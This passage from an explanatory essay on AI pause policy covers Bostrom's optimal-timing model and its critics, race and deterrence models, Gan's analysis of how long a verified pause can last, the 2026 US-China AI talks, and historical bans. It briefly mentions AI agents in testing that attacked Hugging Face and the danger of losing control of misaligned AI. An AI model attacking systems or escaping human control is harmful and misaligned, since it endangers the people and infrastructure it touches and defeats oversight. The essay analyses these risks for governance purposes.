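The appendix to Bostrom's paper reaches the same rule by calculus. He sets m0 at 0.025 (1/40) and m1 at about 0.0007 (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50%, the rule gives these waits:

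| r | Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, more people die of ordinary causes during a year's wait than the added safety is expected to save, so it's better to launch at once. When research is very fast, it's worth waiting for a much lower risk, but researchers get there quickly. The best wait is longest when research moves at a speed between these extremes. With a starting risk of 50%, no value of r makes the best wait longer than about ten years.

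The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that everyone faces the same constant risk and lives another 40 years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people is only about 0.8% a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, with r at 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes about 20 years instead of 9.5. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 20 years.

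The result also depends on how people value a longer life. The next table uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, again for a 50% starting risk. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last row assumes that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

| What the model includes | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
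|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less each year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices hardly affect the best launch time if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, they can change it from immediately to 29 years from now. Even a launch at the "best" time can be very dangerous; in the last row, where risk falls 10% a year, it still has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

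### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before putting it to full use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work, and to slow down once they have made the easy discoveries.

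In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years and by less than a quarter over the next five. If AGI is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years.

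If developers could skip the five years before AGI, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, even though the final risk would be about 26% instead of 20%. This is because, at Bostrom's death rate, about 12% of people now alive would die in those five years. At the actual rate only about 4% would die, and more people now alive would survive if developers took the five years. The case for a late pause is therefore stronger than the case for hurrying to reach it.

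In Bostrom's model, the AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it, so researchers can study a finished system during a late pause without that danger. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a late pause could be dangerous too. Gan's model includes the risk from systems already in use, and in that model a late pause rarely does much better than an early one.

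Bostrom also considers a developer that tests the system and decides when to launch based on the results. He assumes a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so it would pass three in a row about half the time. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In his model, they still improve the decision if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

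### How a pause can do harm

Like Carlsmith, Bostrom warns that a badly planned pause could concentrate power or make a better one harder to introduce later. A pause that comes too early, for example, might persuade people that pausing is pointless. He adds that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it.

Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. An international ban could last much longer but would be more likely to become permanent. He does not derive a specific policy from his models, and he accepts that calls for a pause might have good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

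*AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a five-year pause can be worth the preventable deaths even if the risk of AI ruin is only 5%. About 4% of people now alive would die in that time. If only the survival of people now alive counted, the pause would have to cut the risk from 5% to roughly 1% to break even. A smaller cut would be enough if future generations also counted. The paper also says critics should judge the best pause that supporters could realistically get, not one that ignores the side effects. This is a fair standard, but Bostrom's list is still useful for working out what such a pause would have to avoid.

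### Objections to Bostrom's argument

#### Future generations

Extinction would end humanity's future as well as the lives of people now alive. A commenter on LessWrong reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, while the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

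Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can use the same rule, with m0 as the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% and a successful launch removes it, the launch should be delayed until its own risk falls to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and r is 0.1, this takes about 39 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile, in theory, if they made extinction less likely.

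In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the focus on living people as a complete moral view, but thinks it could be part of a better one and is worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But most people could reject a large risk of extinction without valuing distant generations as much as living people. In the commenter's calculation, even moderate concern for those generations can change the answer by a decade.

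#### Averages and consent

In the first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Another commenter pointed this out and called such a plan horrible. The 97% chance that everyone dies may be even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to continue human life. Bostrom answered that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also suggested that killing people to benefit others may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

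The average also hides conflicts between people. With r at 0.1 and a 50% starting risk, someone who expects to live five more years would do best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects 60 would do best to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain.

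In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He rejects the idea of telling them that they misunderstand their own interests and going ahead anyway, which he considers paternalism.

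Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers will remember the surgery analogy and the call for speed, but Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. When a commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He defended the analogy by saying that an analysis can inform a patient's choice without making it for them, but a few companies or governments could make the choice about AGI for billions of people.

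#### The assumed cure

Bostrom admits that he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". A larger number would hardly change the timing rule, since even endless life would raise the acceptable risk only from 19% to 20% with r at 0.1. But a much smaller number would change it a lot. If success extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the best wait from a 50% starting risk would rise from 9.5 years to about 20.

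The treatment also has to reach people. If only one person in 100 received it, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the 97% limit would fall to about 25%.

Less dangerous AI could also provide some of the cures, as Aguirre hopes. If it doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait would rise from 9.5 to about 16 years. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower approach, but notes that progress has been slow so far. He models what happens if death rates fall before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. The likelihood matters because the surgery analogy is strongest when the patient has no other treatment.

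### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Leaving aside the benefits to people now alive, waiting could also make humanity less likely to survive in the long term. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress might make an eventual catastrophe less likely. A civilisation that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. It also gets rich sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution may as countries develop.

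Suppose a civilisation must pass through three stages, with extinction risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, before it is safe. If each stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 22%. Passing through the stages twice as fast lowers it to about 12%.

The argument depends on people already living with dangerous technology, so that standing still isn't safe. Under that assumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version finds that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from each new step. A passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026) explains that merely bringing risky experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged. If yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, going faster increases the total. For example, if one experiment a year carries a 0.1% yearly risk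 and two carry 0.4%, ten experiments would add about 1% over ten years but about 2% over five.

The 2024 version also covers the case where all technology, including safety technology, speeds up. A race to build AGI could speed up AI capabilities much more than the means of controlling them. The model is therefore a better argument for general economic growth than for racing ahead with AI.

Wealth may not lead to caution either. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Aschenbrenner also allows in his original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth itself adds a lot of risk and research soon brings diminishing returns.

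### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of growth. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Bostrom summarises, a society chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In a simple version, it should stop when

growth rate = yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

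The value of a year of life is measured here in years of consumption, and it rises as people get richer and extra consumption matters less to them. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the society should use AI for 40 years before stopping, with a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it should stop after about 4.5 years, with a risk of about 4%. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. If AI also reduces ordinary deaths, people should accept much more risk, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

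Money could also make AI safer without a long delay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. In Bostrom's model, if such spending raised r from 0.1 to 0.5, it would halve the wait and cut the risk at launch from 19% to under 5%. So if money can speed up safety research that much, even someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to pay for it.

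### Computing power that builds up

A pause can stop companies from training stronger models while chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When the pause ends, developers could use the accumulated chips and better methods to advance very suddenly. Bostrom shares Carlsmith's fear that people would then have too little time to adapt. In the extreme case, a pause might last until anyone could train a dangerous model on a home computer.

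Genewein and colleagues' figures imply 12-fold yearly growth. At that rate, the first training run after a four-month pause could be about 2.3 times as powerful as the last one before it, and the first after a two-year pause could be 144 times as powerful. This is mostly an argument against long pauses that cover only training. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research and chips, and a regulator could raise the permitted size of training runs in stages.

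### Investment that may not return

The opposite fear is that the industry would lose momentum. Investors might put their money elsewhere, and skilled researchers would follow. Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic and more willing to fight over limited resources. One commenter replied that the economy prospered before advanced AI, but suddenly losing expected income can still hurt it.

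These two drawbacks partly offset each other. If investment falls sharply, companies buy fewer chips, so less computing power accumulates. If investors keep spending because they expect the pause to end, more computing power accumulates but less momentum is lost. A critic of pauses therefore can't count both drawbacks in full. The loss would also be smaller if companies could still sell their existing models, as most of the proposals allow.

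Much depends on whether investors believe the pause will end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance it would never end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. Officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way, especially if they were neither old nor ill and had little to lose personally by waiting.

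### Technologies that people have paused

The record on whether bans are eventually lifted is mixed. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift them, unless the bans become impossible to enforce.

Other research pauses did end. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the experiments could resume with safety precautions, and genetic engineering later became a large industry. In 2014 the United States stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then lifted the pause in 2017 after introducing a new review process.

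The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 is closer to what critics of an AI pause fear. Weapons designers kept working during the moratorium, and in 1961 the Soviet Union ended it with dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off.

These cases are too few to show how often pauses become permanent, and none involved a technology that could speed up its own development. They do suggest that the reason for a pause affects how it ends. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to continue their experiments and needed to make them safe, while many people would oppose human cloning even if it were safe. A pause on AI could end or become permanent, since some supporters want superintelligence later and others don't want it at all. The biologists at Asilomar also already knew how to contain microbes in a laboratory, an advantage that an AI pause would lack today.

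## Can a developer or country hold back while rivals advance?

A developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and a less careful rival may take its place. Developers can therefore keep racing even when they would all prefer a slower pace, because each expects the others to keep going. Whether any of them can hold back depends on how large its lead is, how dangerous the race is and how well rivals can check on each other.

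### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

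A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts its precautions until a further cut would add more danger than it is worth in extra chances of winning. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all settle on the same level:

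safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams reduces safety because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. Each of five equal teams wins one time in five, but cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning as much as it did with fewer teams.

The next table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At this value, differences in skill between teams can be up to twice as large as the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions.

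| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge adds danger here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Sometimes, though, knowledge lowers the risk. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams face a 42% risk if they know everything and a 56% risk if each knows only its own capability.

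People seem to react similarly to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development.

### When better safety methods make AI faster instead

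A breakthrough in safety might not make an AI race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. Suppose a company accepts a 5% risk of disaster to keep up with its rivals. A new method that halves the risk of every system would let it build the same system at a 2.5% risk, or a stronger one whose risk falls from 10% to 5%. If competition pushes every company towards the stronger system, the breakthrough makes AI more capable but leaves the risk unchanged.

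Companies that are already going as fast as they practically can have no extra performance to gain, so a better safety method just makes their systems safer. Small advances in safety may therefore help most with reckless companies and be partly wasted on moderately careful ones. In the model, a safety advance can raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice.

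The effect weakens the case for relying on safety research alone. Estimates of how much a year of research would reduce risk usually assume a fixed pace of development, but companies might respond to the research by developing AI faster.

### Does greater danger make rivals stop?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released December 2025) argues that rivals would not stop even if the danger became very great. It describes a "suicide region" in which each player rushes to deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

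In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize, V. The AI is aligned with probability p, and if it isn't, both players lose D. Deploying the AI costs I.

- Leader's expected payoff: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- Follower's expected payoff: −(1 − p) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which role is better. Leading beats following whenever p × V is greater than I, however large D is. If p is 0.8, V is 20, D is 100 and I is 10, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each would rather be the one to deploy.

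With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. If D were ten times as large, the region would extend to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Fear of a careless rival adds to the pressure. If a company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%, then by its own estimate, deploying first also lowers the chance of a misaligned AI by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. As a result, the people most worried about a catastrophe may race the hardest.

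The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. That would be worth 0 to both players, which is better than losing 14 or 20. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't. The result shows that fear alone may not stop a race, but it doesn't rule out an agreement. One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize. In this example, promising the loser 40% would eliminate the suicide region.

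In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only when the more capable company's progress gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, they can't both keep racing forever, because each does better by holding back. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

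The difference comes from whether holding back averts the danger. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company avoids the danger if it and its rival both pause. Their model is a better guide while both sides can still see and respond to each other's moves, and Tan's fits a final stage of the race in which neither can.

Secrecy is therefore dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities usually makes things worse, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once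 and can't react to each other. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have many chances to react.

### The case for staying ahead

Many people in American politics and industry think the United States should race to build AGI because losing to China would itself be a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) carefully sets out the argument for this view before arguing against it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate every other country. An authoritarian state could use that power to make its rule permanent and spread it abroad. If such a state is racing or soon will be, a democracy that holds back risks losing its freedom for good.

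Supporters add that a slower race would delay AGI's benefits, along with any alignment research that depends on advanced models.

A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. Amodei's plan relies on American companies being far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken, an option they would not have if the country had fallen behind. A government could protect the lead by restricting chip exports and guarding its companies' methods, without speeding up its own development. This is probably the most persuasive version of the argument, but it works only if the leader slows down before its lead runs out.

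### The case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if most of the assumptions behind it are true. They list several independent ways a race could end in catastrophe, including nuclear war. If AI could find an enemy's missile submarines, for example, a surprise attack would look more feasible, and countries would have to treat even ambiguous warnings as real. Solving alignment would not remove this danger. Reducing it requires diplomacy, laws and institutions, which are harder to speed up than software development.

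They also think a race weakens the research meant to make it safe. Much of that research is meant to find dangers, and Carlsmith also argues that finding them is of little use to a developer that can't stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

The second point assumes that safety research doesn't speed up as much as development does. If AI made both twice as fast, safety researchers would get as much done on each generation of AI as before. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and AI systems away from safety work, so the assumption seems reasonable in a race.

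They also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. It might need a very large lead to do so, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. The winner would not dominate anyone if it lost control of its own AI.

They summarise the argument with payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, but a country still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

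The case for holding back therefore depends on whether a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, the country's payoff from racing is 1. Holding back has a higher expected payoff if it keeps the rival's chance of racing below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe restraint would have this effect, and they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. In 2025 they also argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and many of the best models were openly available. That claim is harder to defend now that Trump has rejected a slowdown in favour of winning.

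### How long a lead lasts

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of a single developer to two countries. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both numbers are taken from estimates by the AI Futures Project.

Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower makes most of its progress by copying. Gan calculates that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial speed and closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, less remains to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

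The table shows the risk of a global catastrophe if the follower races at full speed, depending on what the leader does. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends when either country reaches AI that beats top experts at everything, perhaps because the winner can block threats from the other. The second assumes that the danger lasts until both countries reach that level.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger lasts until both arrive |
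|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

The last two rules make the leader's own AI safer. Without a follower, they would reduce the risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But they slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two very dangerous projects run at the same time. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better. The AI Futures Project has proposed versions of all three rules, so a regulator choosing among them would need to know how close the nearest foreign rival is.

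Better security would give the leader more time. If it halved the rate of copying, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up, and the leader could pause long enough to reduce the risk from 29% to 18%. All these figures assume the same disputed 75% starting risk as Gan's single-developer model. The leader's caution also reduces the risk much less if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes.

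### How long an agreement can last

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. In the version where the danger ends once AGI first arrives, a joint pause lowers the risk to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. But either country could restart in secret.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped in time gets 3.2, and the one that kept waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least

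(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

"In time" means before the follower overtakes the leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can go faster, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

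Inspectors with less time need to look harder, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement once the follower could overtake in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Agreement can last until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
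| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It can't start |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections.

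The dates depend on invented payoffs, which assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40% if both race. With the much higher risks from Gan's own simulation, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Deterrence is also limited, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

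The problem is severe for a five-year pause like the one in *AI 2040*, because computing power that doubled every six months would grow about 1,000-fold before the pause ended. The pause in *AI 2040* comes at a later stage of development than the one Gan models, so his dates don't apply to it directly. But his formula for two equally capable countries suggests that slower growth in computing power would help. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give a cheater a decisive lead, the agreement lasts 12.4 months when computing power doubles every six months, and five years when it doubles only about every three years.

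A long pause would therefore probably have to slow the growth in chips or make inspections much cheaper. MIRI's draft agreement would partly do this by keeping large groups of chips in monitored facilities, where they would be harder to use in secret.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in May. The United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

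At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presents the agreement to create a safety channel as the main result on AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes only an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss how the two countries could notify each other of incidents.

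Days later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

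In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

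Experience with nuclear arms control suggests that much is still missing. Gan cites an American assessment of START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating matters and having countermeasures ready in time. A channel for reporting incidents helps only with collecting information, and only if the governments use it honestly.

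Arms-control scholars also disagree about how much to expect from arms control. Coe and Vaynman, whose 2020 work Gan discusses, argue that it is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Carlsmith's worry that inspectors would learn how a rival's AI works is an example. Baker, who applied lessons from nuclear verification to AI in 2023, focuses more on making treaties work, and stresses detecting violations quickly and updating the rules as the technology changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the superpowers managed to cooperate during the Cold War.

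### Can competing companies agree to slow down?

Companies in the same country also face a legal obstacle. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

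American law usually treats an agreement between rivals differently from similar decisions that each makes alone. A company can delay its own model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did, without asking anyone. The legal risk grows when companies discuss how long each will wait, but they would need that information to trust each other.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research. A limit on the pace of AI development would carry less legal risk as a law that applied to every company, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

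Before any such law exists, fear of lawsuits could still do harm by discouraging companies from saying publicly that they will hold back. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same, and public statements are one of the few ways to create that expectation.

### The ozone layer and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is among the clearest successes of international restraint. Nearly every country joined it and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

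Frontier AI resembles this case. Few companies can build it, they depend on chips from a few suppliers, and an AI catastrophe, like the loss of the ozone layer, would harm everyone. A coalition that controlled the chips could refuse to sell them to countries outside an agreement. But ozone-depleting chemicals gave no country a decisive military advantage, and there is no agreed substitute for AGI, although supporters of tool AI think tool AI is one.

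The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, shows how restraint can fail. It banned the development of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

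AI research shares the features that made this cheating possible. It needs little space, it looks much like permitted work, and a secret advance could have great military value. Training a frontier model, however, currently requires enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and monitor. As methods improve and developers need fewer chips, cheating on an AI agreement would become more like hiding a biological weapons programme.
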